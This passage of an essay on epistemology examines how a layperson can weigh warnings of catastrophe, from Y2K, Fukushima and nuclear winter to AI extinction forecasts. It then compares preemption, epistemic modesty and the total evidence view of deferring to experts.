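Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would treat the year 2000 as 1900. Engineers and governments agreed that the fault was real but disagreed about how much harm it would do. Some people predicted long power cuts and bank failures, and the economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a global recession at 70 per cent. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. When the date arrived, there was no general breakdown, but there were scattered errors, some of them serious for the people concerned. In Sheffield, for example, a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

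We would expect a quiet New Year if the warnings were exaggerated, but also if they were right and the repairs worked. Suppose a layperson starts with even odds that the danger was serious. If it was, thorough repairs would have led to a quiet New Year perhaps 95 per cent of the time, and if it wasn't, the New Year would have been quiet anyway. Seeing a quiet New Year should then lower her credence that the danger was serious only from 50 to about 49 per cent.

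Countries that made few repairs provide better evidence. If a serious fault would have left such a country undisturbed only 30 per cent of the time, a quiet New Year there should lower her credence to 23 per cent. Sceptics pointed out that Italy and other countries that had started late also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs replied that these countries depended less on computers and used software that foreign suppliers had already fixed. If so, 30 per cent is too low, and the quiet New Year in these countries is weaker evidence against a serious fault than the sceptics thought.

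Before 2000, an outsider could have judged the Y2K fault separately from the predicted collapse. Engineers could demonstrate the fault by setting a computer's clock forward. The most alarming forecasts depended on thousands of small failures combining to stop an economy, and nobody could run a similar test of that.

### The tsunami estimates at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant stood on ground about 10 metres above the sea, and its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2002 a Japanese government committee concluded that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the ocean trench off north-eastern Japan, including near the plant. It put the chance within 30 years at about 20 per cent for the whole trench and about 6 per cent for any particular stretch. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that such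 an earthquake near Fukushima could send water as high as 15.7 metres at the site. Executives doubted the committee's assumption, asked a civil engineering society to study it further, and did not raise the defences. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

The executives could have seen a problem even if the committee had not convinced them. A 6 per cent chance in 30 years is about 1 in 500 a year. Someone who thought the committee had only a one in ten chance of being right should still have put the risk at about 1 in 5,000 a year. International guidance for existing reactors recommends keeping the chance of severe core damage from all causes below 1 in 10,000 a year.

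An outsider could have read the committee's assessment and the work of geologists who had found sand left far inland by a tsunami in 869, but not the 15.7-metre figure, which TEPCO gave to the regulator only four days before the disaster. The earthquake was also much larger than the one the committee had described, so the estimate was close partly by luck. Even with hindsight, Japanese judges have disagreed about the case. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay about 13 trillion yen in damages, but a higher court reversed the decision in 2025.

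### Nuclear winter

In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to cool the middle of continents to between −15 and −25°C. They acknowledged that their model had no oceans to supply heat. Three years later Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere and found much milder cooling, which people called "nuclear autumn".

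There has been no nuclear war to settle the question, but some events have tested parts of the argument. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt farming in South Asia. It didn't, because little of the smoke rose high enough. But in 2017, smoke from Canadian forest fires reached the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed it and it rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres, roughly as the nuclear winter models would predict.

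The scientific dispute is still largely about smoke. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos simulated fires after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and found too little soot in the stratosphere to cause a severe winter. Alan Robock and other supporters of the original warning objected that the simulated area contained too little flammable material. In 2025 a committee of the US National Academies, at Congress's request, reviewed what is known about each step from explosions through fires, smoke and climate to food supplies, and found large gaps.

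A layperson could have learned early on that the danger of nuclear winter depended on how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise. She could not have decided whom to believe by comparing the two sides' interests, since Sagan campaigned for disarmament and Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons. More than forty years later, she still can't count nuclear winter as either a true warning or a false alarm.

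### Why base rates are hard to find

A *base rate* is the share of similar past cases in which something happened, and the *reference class* is the set of cases counted as similar. These four cases can't supply a base rate because, like Challenger, they are famous. There may be many little-known coastal plants where engineers disregarded a high estimate of wave height and no such wave has come.

The choice of reference class can determine how credible a warning seems. Someone assessing a warning about AI might compare it with past predictions that the world would end, none of which came true. She might compare AI with earlier technologies such as electricity, which changed societies without threatening human survival. Or she might compare it with the arrival of a more capable species, which has often gone badly for less capable ones. Each comparison captures something about AI, and history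 can't show which similarity matters. To choose between them, she has to examine the argument behind the warning, including, for example, whether AI systems will act on goals of their own, like animals and unlike electricity.

Even a suitable reference class may be too small to rule out a serious risk. Suppose she finds 20 independent warnings of human extinction that rested on reasons as good as those for the new one, and all 20 were false. At 95 per cent confidence, this record excludes only a rate of true warnings above about 14 per cent. The new warning could still have a one in ten chance of being right, which would be very serious.

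The record of human extinction is also certain to be empty, whatever the true rate, because nobody would be left to record it. The same problem weakened the argument from the Earth's survival in the collider debate. It does not affect disasters that leave most people alive, so a layperson can learn something from the frequency of plagues, industrial accidents and near misses with nuclear weapons. But she then has to judge how much more likely a small disaster is than one that kills everybody.

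Warnings can also help prevent the disasters they predict. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Governments restricted the gases, and the worst losses never came. Someone who judges warnings only by whether the disaster happened would count this one as a false alarm. Reassurances can make a disaster more likely by discouraging precautions. TEPCO's confidence in its lower estimate was one reason the plant had no better defences when the tsunami came.

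### The argument from failed doomsday predictions

Sceptics often answer a new warning by listing old ones that came to nothing, such as fears about overpopulation or coffee. In 2024 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander pointed out that people had also worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, which killed or poisoned many people. Examples of one kind of mistake do not show that the other kind is rarer.

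Examples of false alarms are weak evidence because people go looking for them. A sceptic who searches for a false alarm will find one whether they make up 10 or 90 per cent of all warnings, so finding one does not help to show which figure is right. A warning chosen at random would be much more informative. It would be nine times as likely to turn out false if 90 per cent of warnings were false as it would if 10 per cent were.

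Alexander admitted that people on his own side make the same mistake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had found this a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligent AI was impossible. But a single case can refute only complete certainty, which few people have.

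Alexander doubted that anyone had made a proper count, or perhaps ever could. In a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner had attempted part of one by examining 88 health and environmental warnings that critics had called false alarms. They judged that only four clearly were. This suggests that people are too quick to call a warning false, but it doesn't show what share of all warnings are false, because the 88 were not a random sample. None of them predicted human extinction, either.

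Failed doomsday predictions are better evidence about people than about technology. They show that intelligent people can become convinced a catastrophe is coming when it isn't, so the fact that some people are convinced should raise a layperson's credence less than it otherwise would. She would need to look separately at how often people have been wrongly convinced that they were safe.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

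Forecasters can avoid relying on remembered cases by collecting predictions in advance and scoring all of them. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on particular risks. The institute wanted to learn whether the two groups could persuade each other, and whether good short-term forecasters hold distinctive views about long-term risks.

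The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined, and an account Hadshar wrote with the institute gives those for AI. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
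| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% (AI experts) |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |

Forecasters can't be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting extinction, so for questions about years after 2030 the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would forecast. People who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk, which could mean that the lower estimates are more accurate. But superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

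Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams from their own group, and then joined mixed teams to argue with the other group. They could earn money for persuasive explanations. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. This would be puzzling if the participants had weighed evidence impartially, but Karger and colleagues find it less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially on distant questions where events will not soon prove them wrong. They found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

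Some participants blamed the format. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey thought participants had spread their efforts to persuade each other too thinly over 59 questions, and he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. If the tournament did lack such experts, the disagreement over AI was partly between two groups of non-specialists.

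Who took part may also have widened the gap. About 42 per cent of the experts and 9 per cent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on existential risk. One commenter on the announcement noted that 51 per cent of experts dropped out, against 19 per cent of superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. A general tendency to see the world as dangerous would explain this better than special knowledge of AI.

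Alexander noticed that the two groups gave similar answers on questions with plenty of past data, such as climate warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. They disagreed about events that had never happened. Waiting will do little to settle those disagreements. Suppose someone considers the 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent estimates of AI extinction by 2100 equally likely to be right. If no such extinction has happened by then, they should still give the higher estimate a 49.3 per cent chance.

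### What the scoring showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. The table gives the average probability each group gave to the actual outcome. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are sets of test questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

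| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so it counts in the experts' favour by that factor. The four outcomes are not independent, because a person who underestimated the general pace of AI progress would have been wrong about all of them for the same reason. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the four ratios, which would give a factor of about 65.

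The experts made larger errors than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost 3.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 4.50, but it cost 7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

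Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also concludes. Both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that continued the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that didn't occur. A rule that assumes nothing will change cannot help predict an unprecedented event, however well it scores in ordinary years.

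The institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently favour either higher or lower estimates.

This weakens the case for deferring to people on the basis of their track records. A person who trusts superforecasters about AI extinction assumes that the skill they showed on questions about the next year or two carries over to the next 75. If that skill helped people estimate such long-term risks, the more accurate forecasters should have tended towards a particular view. They didn't, so a layperson can't use accuracy to choose between 0.38 and 3 per cent. Track records still give her a reason to prefer either group to the general public on short-term questions.

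Forecasting skill could still be relevant to long-term risk. The participants differed little in accuracy, and 38 questions are a noisy measure of it, so the institute could have missed a real but modest connection. More questions will have answers in 2030. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treated the forecasts as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, while warning that they were not necessarily correct. For now, support for that description has to come less from the forecasters' earlier successes than from the forecasts' other merits, such as the time participants spent on them and the reasons they wrote down.

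### Judging one person by past predictions

A person's track record can also be a reason to doubt their warning. In 2022 Yudkowsky was writing as if AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, replied in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

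His evidence included these predictions:

- In 1999 Yudkowsky, then about 20, expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and thought it would probably lead to human extinction.
- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described a few programmers with little computing power making a discovery that let their AI rapidly improve itself and transform the world. Garfinkel thought the following decade, in which progress had depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, counted against this.

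Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky, so Garfinkel's list is open to the same objection as a sceptic's list of false alarms. It is somewhat stronger than the sceptic's list because the 1999 prediction closely resembles the later one. In both, Yudkowsky was highly confident that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

The main critic in the comments, who signed as Richard, answered that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. He argued that cautious researchers have made fewer mistakes partly because they have made fewer bold claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, but thought readers should correct for this and then give the corrected view a lot of weight. In his example, Yudkowsky is 90 per cent sure of some key claims and other researchers are 10 per cent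 sure. Halving Yudkowsky's figure to 45 and giving it 30 per cent of the weight produces a credence of about 20 per cent. He thought the difference between 10 and 20 per cent was small compared with the other uncertainties in deciding which research to fund.

Another commenter replied that the exact probability can matter enormously when dividing money between preventing extinction from AI and preventing it from engineered pandemics. If AI has a 99.99 per cent chance of killing everyone, preventing an engineered pandemic from causing extinction matters in only one in 10,000 possible futures. If the chance is 50 per cent, it matters in half of them.

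Garfinkel later conceded that he had not adequately supported his conclusion about how far to defer to Yudkowsky. He had shown that Yudkowsky made some dramatic mistakes, but had not properly weighed them against Yudkowsky's early insight and long study of the subject. He still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias towards confident, dramatic predictions. He also denied that being early to an idea makes someone a good judge of its probability. For instance, the first scientist to take the idea of a laboratory origin for COVID-19 seriously is not necessarily the best person to say how likely it is.

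Richard and Garfinkel were partly answering different questions. In his early work, Yudkowsky noticed a possible danger when few others did, which is a good reason to read his arguments but a much weaker reason to adopt his figure. To compare his reliability with other researchers', a layperson would need all of his dated predictions and theirs, and many of those researchers never published any.

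## Deciding how much weight to give experts and one's own judgement

By this stage, a layperson may have checked a first-order argument for a catastrophe and found it fairly convincing. She also knows roughly what the experts think, and they may be much less alarmed. Even if they share her worry, she has to decide whether her own assessment should raise her credence above the level that their opinion alone would justify. Track records won't settle this, because nobody has one for predicting unprecedented events.

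### Letting expert opinion replace one's own reasons

The most deferential answer is *preemption*, the view that expert testimony replaces a layperson's own reasons rather than adding to them. In *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski (2012) modelled it on the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of political authority. On this view, how much reason a layperson has to believe an expert doesn't depend on what the expert believes. If a doctor whom a patient rightly trusts had diagnosed a different illness, the patient would have had just as much reason to believe that diagnosis.

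The main argument for deferring completely to experts is that it makes people more accurate. Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, imagines two devices that test whether an object has some property, one right 80 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. Someone who can use only one should use the more accurate one, even if the other is her own eyes. Experts know more about a public question than a layperson and have spent far longer on it. A layperson who thinks the question through therefore gains nothing if she agrees with their consensus, and is probably wrong if she disagrees.

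Where experts are divided, Huemer advises a non-expert to suspend judgement. The experts' disagreement suggests that a typical expert is unreliable on the question, and a non-expert is unlikely to do better. He asks professors who teach critical thinking whether they would adopt a view in moral philosophy because a student who had passed the course had studied the question and endorsed it. Few would, but if they do not trust critical thinking when an average student uses it, it is unclear why the student should.

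This advice treats belief as all or nothing, so it is awkward to apply to a risk. Someone who suspends judgement between the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's two estimates of extinction from AI, 0.38 and 3 per cent, still has an opinion, which is very different from believing that we are completely safe or almost certainly doomed.

Grundmann, in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, argues against compromise with a numerical example. A layperson gives a claim a 10 per cent chance of being true. An authority she considers twice as trustworthy as herself gives it 55 per cent. If she averages the two figures, giving the authority's twice the weight of her own, she arrives at 40 per cent. She now thinks the claim is probably false, although the better judge thinks it is probably true. Grundmann concludes that if she routinely averages, she will sometimes overrule the better judge, and so will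 be less accurate than if she deferred completely.

In another of his examples, someone asks Bryan, a brilliant mental calculator, to add 175,998 and 22,453, and within seconds he answers 198,451. A bystander gains nothing by doing the sum in her head, because she will either get the same answer or get a different one, which almost certainly means she has made a mistake.

The example works because Bryan and the bystander are doing the same sum. Grundmann's definition reflects this by counting a person as an authority for a layperson only if he has very likely considered all of her relevant evidence. Scientists usually meet this condition because they know the kinds of evidence laypeople bring, but they may often fail to meet it when a risk is hard to test. Many AI experts are unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, so a layperson who has read an argument that depends on it cannot assume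 that they have considered that argument.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, objected that preemption would require people to accept even an obviously absurd claim if an expert made it. She thought they would do better to defer unless the claim is highly doubtful. But they can recognise a doubtful claim only by using the reasons that they must set aside under preemption.

Grundmann replies that true claims often look absurd to laypeople. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show that it isn't there, then lets the contestant switch to the remaining one. Switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, yet about 85 per cent of people in studies refuse to switch. Worsnip adds that Lackey's objection is weaker against a broad consensus than against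 a single expert. It is hard to imagine most of the real experts in a field asserting something absurd, and if they did, a layperson might have to believe it anyway, because scientific truths can be very strange.

Someone who doubts the answer to the Monty Hall puzzle can check it by playing the game a hundred times with three cards, but someone who finds a predicted catastrophe absurd has no such test. Her sense of what is absurd comes from a life in which nothing like the catastrophe has happened, so Lackey's exception for absurd claims would let her dismiss almost any warning of an unprecedented disaster, whatever the evidence. The objection does show that preemption can't be right in every case, but how absurd a warning seems is a poor guide to whether to reject it.

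Preemption also leaves a layperson more to judge than its name suggests, because Grundmann rules out only reasons that belong to the expert's own field. The layperson may still consider credentials, signs of bias, the opinions of colleagues, and logic. Peter Duesberg, a famous molecular biologist, denied that a virus causes AIDS and influenced the South African government, whose failure to provide antiretroviral drugs led to hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. Someone who knew no virology could have learned that Duesberg had published his case in leading journals and that his colleagues had considered and rejected it. By the same standard, a strict preemptionist could have rejected the claim that the Brookhaven collider was safe for 500 million years, which failed a check by multiplication, and NASA's inference that the shuttle must be reliable because it carried people.

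Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) pointed out that preemption looks odd when a layperson already agrees with the authority, perhaps for the same good reasons, because the layperson must then discard those reasons. Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raised the problem of experts who prey on those who trust them. Grundmann's book *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026) answers the ten most common challenges.

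### Counting oneself as one vote

*Epistemic modesty* means giving one's own opinion some weight, but no more than an equally good opinion from anyone else. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* defends a strong version, in which one's credence should depend almost entirely on the views of experts and *epistemic peers* (people as well informed and as good at judging the question as oneself).

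Lewis imagines two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They have told each other all their reasons, and Adam's credence is still 0.8 and Beatrice's 0.4. An outsider, Oliver, knows only these two figures and that Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges. His best estimate is 0.6. If they had the same argument about 10,000 trees, Oliver would make smaller errors by averaging their credences than by favouring either of them. Adam and Beatrice know everything that Oliver knows, so Lewis thinks they should move to 0.6 as well. Adam may not understand why the shape of the leaves fails to persuade Beatrice, but he has no reason to think that she is the one missing something.

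Averaging more people's guesses gives a more accurate estimate, because some of their errors cancel. If the guesses scatter independently around the truth, the average of ten typically has about a third of the error of a single guess, and the average of a hundred has a tenth. But experts' errors are seldom independent, so averaging their guesses helps much less.

Splitting the difference also depends on Adam and Beatrice having the same evidence. Suppose both began with even odds, and then Adam saw only the leaves and Beatrice only the bark. His evidence favours an oak by 4 to 1, and hers counts against it by 3 to 2. Together they give odds of 8 to 3, or about 73 per cent, whereas splitting the difference would give only 60. Lewis recommends meeting in the middle even when peers know nothing but each other's credences, which is too simple because the right answer depends on how far their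 evidence overlaps.

#### Aumann's agreement theorem

A theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 seems to support modesty. It concerns two people who start with the same prior probabilities and revise them perfectly by the rules of probability. If their credences in some claim are *common knowledge*, the credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end.

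Suppose two inspectors begin with even odds that a valve is faulty, and each privately runs a test that gives the right result three times in four. The first inspector's test indicates a fault, so she announces 75 per cent. The second inspector's test indicates no fault, so he announces 25 per cent. Each can now work out the other's result, and both move to 50 per cent. If both tests had indicated a fault, both inspectors would have announced 75 per cent and then moved to 90 per cent. In both cases they agree because each learns the other's evidence from the announcement, not because they compromise.

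These conditions rarely hold for predictions of catastrophe. People start with different priors, for instance about how often new technologies turn out far worse than anyone expected. They make mistakes in reasoning and suspect one another of making them. Unlike the inspectors' figures, an announced figure of 5 per cent does not reveal the evidence behind it. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments for four months without converging, so at least one of Aumann's conditions must have failed. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson extended Aumann's result to somewhat less perfect reasoners, and concluded that if people with the same priors keep disagreeing, at least one of them has made a mistake. That gives both sides a reason to doubt themselves, but it does not show which side is mistaken or that both should move to the midpoint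 between their estimates.

#### "How are you better?"

People often reject an expert consensus by pointing to the experts' failures or biases. Lewis accepts that experts have failed many times, but asks the critic, "How are you better?" If economists forecast badly, the critic needs a better forecasting record than theirs. If ideology distorts their work, it probably distorts an amateur's views too. Drug companies have bad incentives, but it is easier to produce favourable evidence for a drug that works, so even their research leans somewhat towards the truth. Even if the critic discredits one group of experts, another may still be better placed to judge than she is. Lewis adds that most cranks have a story about why the mainstream ignores them.

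Huemer allows that a layperson may do best to think for herself if nobody has publicly discussed the question, or if bias has kept the experts from seriously trying to answer it. But he sets a similar test, requiring her to have evidence that she is less biased than the experts.

Critics of NASA's risk estimate for the shuttle could have answered Lewis's question by saying that they were using the failure record of other rockets and NASA's managers were not. Many people who reject an estimate of AI risk as too high or too low have no answer that specific.

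Deferring to experts is harder when it is unclear who the experts are. Lewis considers someone in the early 1940s who wonders whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones will soon exist. Specialists in explosives would mostly have said no, while the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. To choose between them, she has to recognise that the question is really about physics, which requires understanding part of the argument. Lewis suggests checking whether explosives experts who talked to the physicists changed their minds, or which group governments believed when they could consult both.

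The first-order reasons experts give also help show which experts are reliable. Suppose a patient considers two doctors equally reliable about sleeping pills, and then one of them defends a pill on homeopathic grounds. It would be strange for the patient to keep giving them equal weight just because she rated them equally before hearing their reasons. But if people may discount experts whenever the experts' arguments seem bad to them, someone who misunderstands economics can discount every economist.

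Strong modesty also seems to undermine itself. Lewis reports that only a minority of epistemologists accept it, so a modest person should apparently defer to the majority and reject it. Lewis answers that we should be modest about everything except modesty, which he admits is inelegant. Huemer faces a similar problem, because most philosophers disagree with him and recommend critical thinking. He replies that he is addressing the experts, who can judge his argument on its merits and then advise everybody else.

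In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a doctoral researcher applied modesty to AI and ended up with extremely wide ranges. He put the chance of AI matching people at planning, research and persuasion within 10 to 40 years at between 5 and 95 per cent, and the chance of a permanent catastrophe if that happened at between 0.1 and 95 per cent. Progress since then would raise the bottom of the first range, but the second shows that deferring to experts settles little when they are so divided. He was most influenced by finding that experts on one side had quietly conceded a point to the other. He thought many sceptics about AI risk accepted much of what the worried side claimed. A layperson can look for such concessions even if she can't judge the argument herself.

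### Adding one's own reasons to the experts'

On the *total evidence view*, expert testimony is strong evidence that a layperson weighs together with her other reasons. Lackey defends this view, though in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* she warned against a general policy of always adding an authority's reasons to one's own or always replacing one's own with the authority's.

Huemer's two devices can support the view if a person can use both. Suppose she starts with even odds and the devices' errors are independent. When the devices agree, the chance that they are right is 86 per cent. When they disagree, the chance that the better device is right is 73 per cent. The weaker device never changes which answer is more likely, but if she ignored it, she would put the chance that the better device is right at 80 per cent in both cases. The difference doesn't matter if she only wants a yes or a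 no, but it does if she is judging a risk, because a reassurance could have either a 14 or a 27 per cent chance of being wrong.

Lewis objects that people who combine their own reasoning with other people's opinions usually count some of the evidence twice. He regards a credence as a summary of a person's reasons. Suppose Adam's credence that a tree is an oak is 0.8 because of its leaves, and Beatrice's is 0.4. Adam moves to 0.6 to give her opinion equal weight, then goes back up to 0.7 because the leaves look so much like an oak's. He has counted the leaves twice, since they were the reason for his original 0.8. A layperson makes the same mistake if she accepts the experts' estimate and then raises it because of an argument they had already taken into account.

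Huemer worries, more practically, that a layperson gains little by including her own impression, since it should have very little weight beside those of many experts, and that people tend to overrate their own impressions. Worsnip thinks that below some level of competence her judgement can only make matters worse. He does not consider it irrational to ignore evidence that one cannot assess, such as raw climate data for someone with no training in statistics. Scott Alexander recommends learned helplessness in this situation.

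On the total evidence view, a layperson should therefore give her own argument extra weight only if she can judge arguments of that kind and the experts have not already allowed for it. Lewis suggests testing the second condition by publishing the argument. If experts then change their minds, the argument was new to them and strong, but if they barely change their minds, she should think less of it. Until then, her credence should be her best forecast of what they would conclude after hearing it. Most laypeople can't get experts to read their arguments about black holes, but they can often find out whether experts have answered someone else's. Hermann Nicolai, for example, replied to Otto Rössler's argument about the Large Hadron Collider.

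### Asking whether an institution has a reason to be right

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Inadequate Equilibria*, thinks that modest people spend too much time assessing themselves and too little assessing particular institutions. He judges an institution by whether anyone gains by getting the answer right and can act on it.

Yudkowsky accepts the prices in large stock markets as if they were his own beliefs, because thousands of skilled people are looking for errors in them and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who spots even a small error in the price of a major share can make a fortune, and her trades help to correct it. He did not trust the Bank of Japan in the same way. He believed that it was creating too little money, which was costing the country trillions of dollars. Its governors received no bonus if the economy grew, and nobody outside the bank could correct their policy or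 profit from knowing that it was wrong. He concluded that a serious mistake by the bank would not be surprising, so he was willing to believe economists who said that it was making one. The bank later began creating money on a huge scale, and he reports that the economy then grew by 2.3 per cent after a period of decline.

Some readers of the book's first chapter questioned the example. One pointed out that between 1992 and 2007 Japanese output per working-age adult grew by 1.4 per cent a year, not far behind 2.0 per cent in the United States, and that unemployment never rose above 5.6 per cent. Another argued that a modest person would have reached the same conclusion by deferring to economists with a good record instead of to the bank. Yudkowsky notes that Nobel laureates had criticised the policy, so he was choosing between experts, which he considers far easier than outdoing them.

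Few institutions would pass his test when predictions of a catastrophe are hard to check. An official who reports a danger may delay a project and anger colleagues, while one who overlooks it will probably retire before anything happens. But researchers who exaggerate a danger may also wait decades to be proved wrong, and nobody who bet on human extinction could collect. The test is a reason to give less weight to experts on both sides, but it doesn't make an outsider's opinion any better. In the case of Japan, the economists' earlier predictions were evidence of whose judgement to trust, but there are no such predictions to check when a catastrophe is unprecedented.

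Outsiders can sometimes test their own judgement cheaply. When a small light box failed to relieve his wife's winter depression, Yudkowsky found no published study of much brighter light. He did not count this against the idea, and spent about 600 dollars on 130 bulbs, after which her symptoms mostly disappeared. One case is weak evidence that the treatment works in general, but the test was inexpensive and the couple soon saw the result. An outsider who is wrong about a technology that might kill everyone has no similar way to discover the mistake.

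Yudkowsky also argues that modest people judge themselves by categories that are far too broad. They reason that most people who think their judgement is above average are wrong, so they should assume the same about themselves. He gives the example of a person who wonders whether she is awake. Dreamers usually think they are awake, and people spend about a third of their lives asleep, so if she considered only her belief that she is awake, she would have to put the chance that she is dreaming at about a third. But she has much more detailed evidence, and the rules of probability require her to use all of it. He thinks someone who has practised calibration and studied common biases should likewise take this into account when she estimates her own reliability.

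The usual reply is that any crank could say the same. Yudkowsky answers that no rule of reasoning can prevent determined misuse, and that it is a mistake to design rules around cranks. This is fair, but it doesn't help someone who wonders whether she is a crank. Waking experience differs from dreaming, but following a subtly flawed argument can feel exactly like following a sound one. She has better grounds for putting herself in a narrower category if others can check what sets her apart, such as a record of calibrated forecasts.

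Lewis replies to Yudkowsky by looking at the track records of people known for being right when the experts were wrong. His impression, which is not based on a count, is that their bold claims came true more often than chance would predict but still failed more often than not. He compares them to venture capitalists, who back many failures for each success. Yudkowsky says he would take modesty very seriously if he saw modest people outperform others. Forecasting tournaments offer some evidence of this on short-term questions, where the median forecast usually beats nearly all the individual forecasters.

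Even if Lewis is right about contrarians, a layperson shouldn't ignore them. Suppose that one in five of a contrarian's bold claims comes true, when one in fifty would be normal for claims so far from the consensus. A new claim from this person deserves a credence of about 20 per cent. The consensus is still more likely to be right, but a 20 per cent chance that a technology will cause a catastrophe is very alarming.

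### One set of evidence under each view

Suppose a layperson thinks a warning has a 1 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99. She learns that the experts believe it, and estimates that they would be ten times as likely to believe it if it were true as if it were false. The odds rise to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 per cent. She has also read a first-order argument for the warning, and thinks it should multiply the odds by 3, allowing for how easily such arguments fool her.

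If the experts have never considered the argument, she can multiply again, which raises the odds to 30 to 99, or about 23 per cent. If they weighed it before they reached their opinion, the factor of 10 already includes it, and she should stay at 9 per cent. The table shows what she should do under each position. For the modesty position, it assumes ten experts whose own credence is 9 per cent.

| Position | Treatment of the evidence | Credence |
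|---|---|---|
| Relying on her own reasoning alone | Multiply the odds by 3 | 3% |
| Preemption | Multiply by 10 and set her own argument aside | 9% |
| Epistemic modesty | Average her own 3% with ten experts' 9% | 8.5% |
| Total evidence, if the experts have weighed the argument | Multiply by 10 | 9% |
| Total evidence, if the argument is new to them | Multiply by 10, then by 3 | 23% |
| Yudkowsky's test, if the experts have little reason to be right | Cut the experts' factor from 10 to, say, 2, then multiply by 3 | 6% |

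Preemption and the total evidence view give the same answer if the experts have weighed the argument. If they haven't, they are no longer authorities for her on this question under Grundmann's definition, so his version of preemption doesn't forbid her from using the argument. So for her, much of the philosophical dispute depends on whether the experts have weighed the argument, which she may be able to look up. If she can't, and thinks the two possibilities equally likely, her credence should be halfway between the two results, at about 16 per cent.

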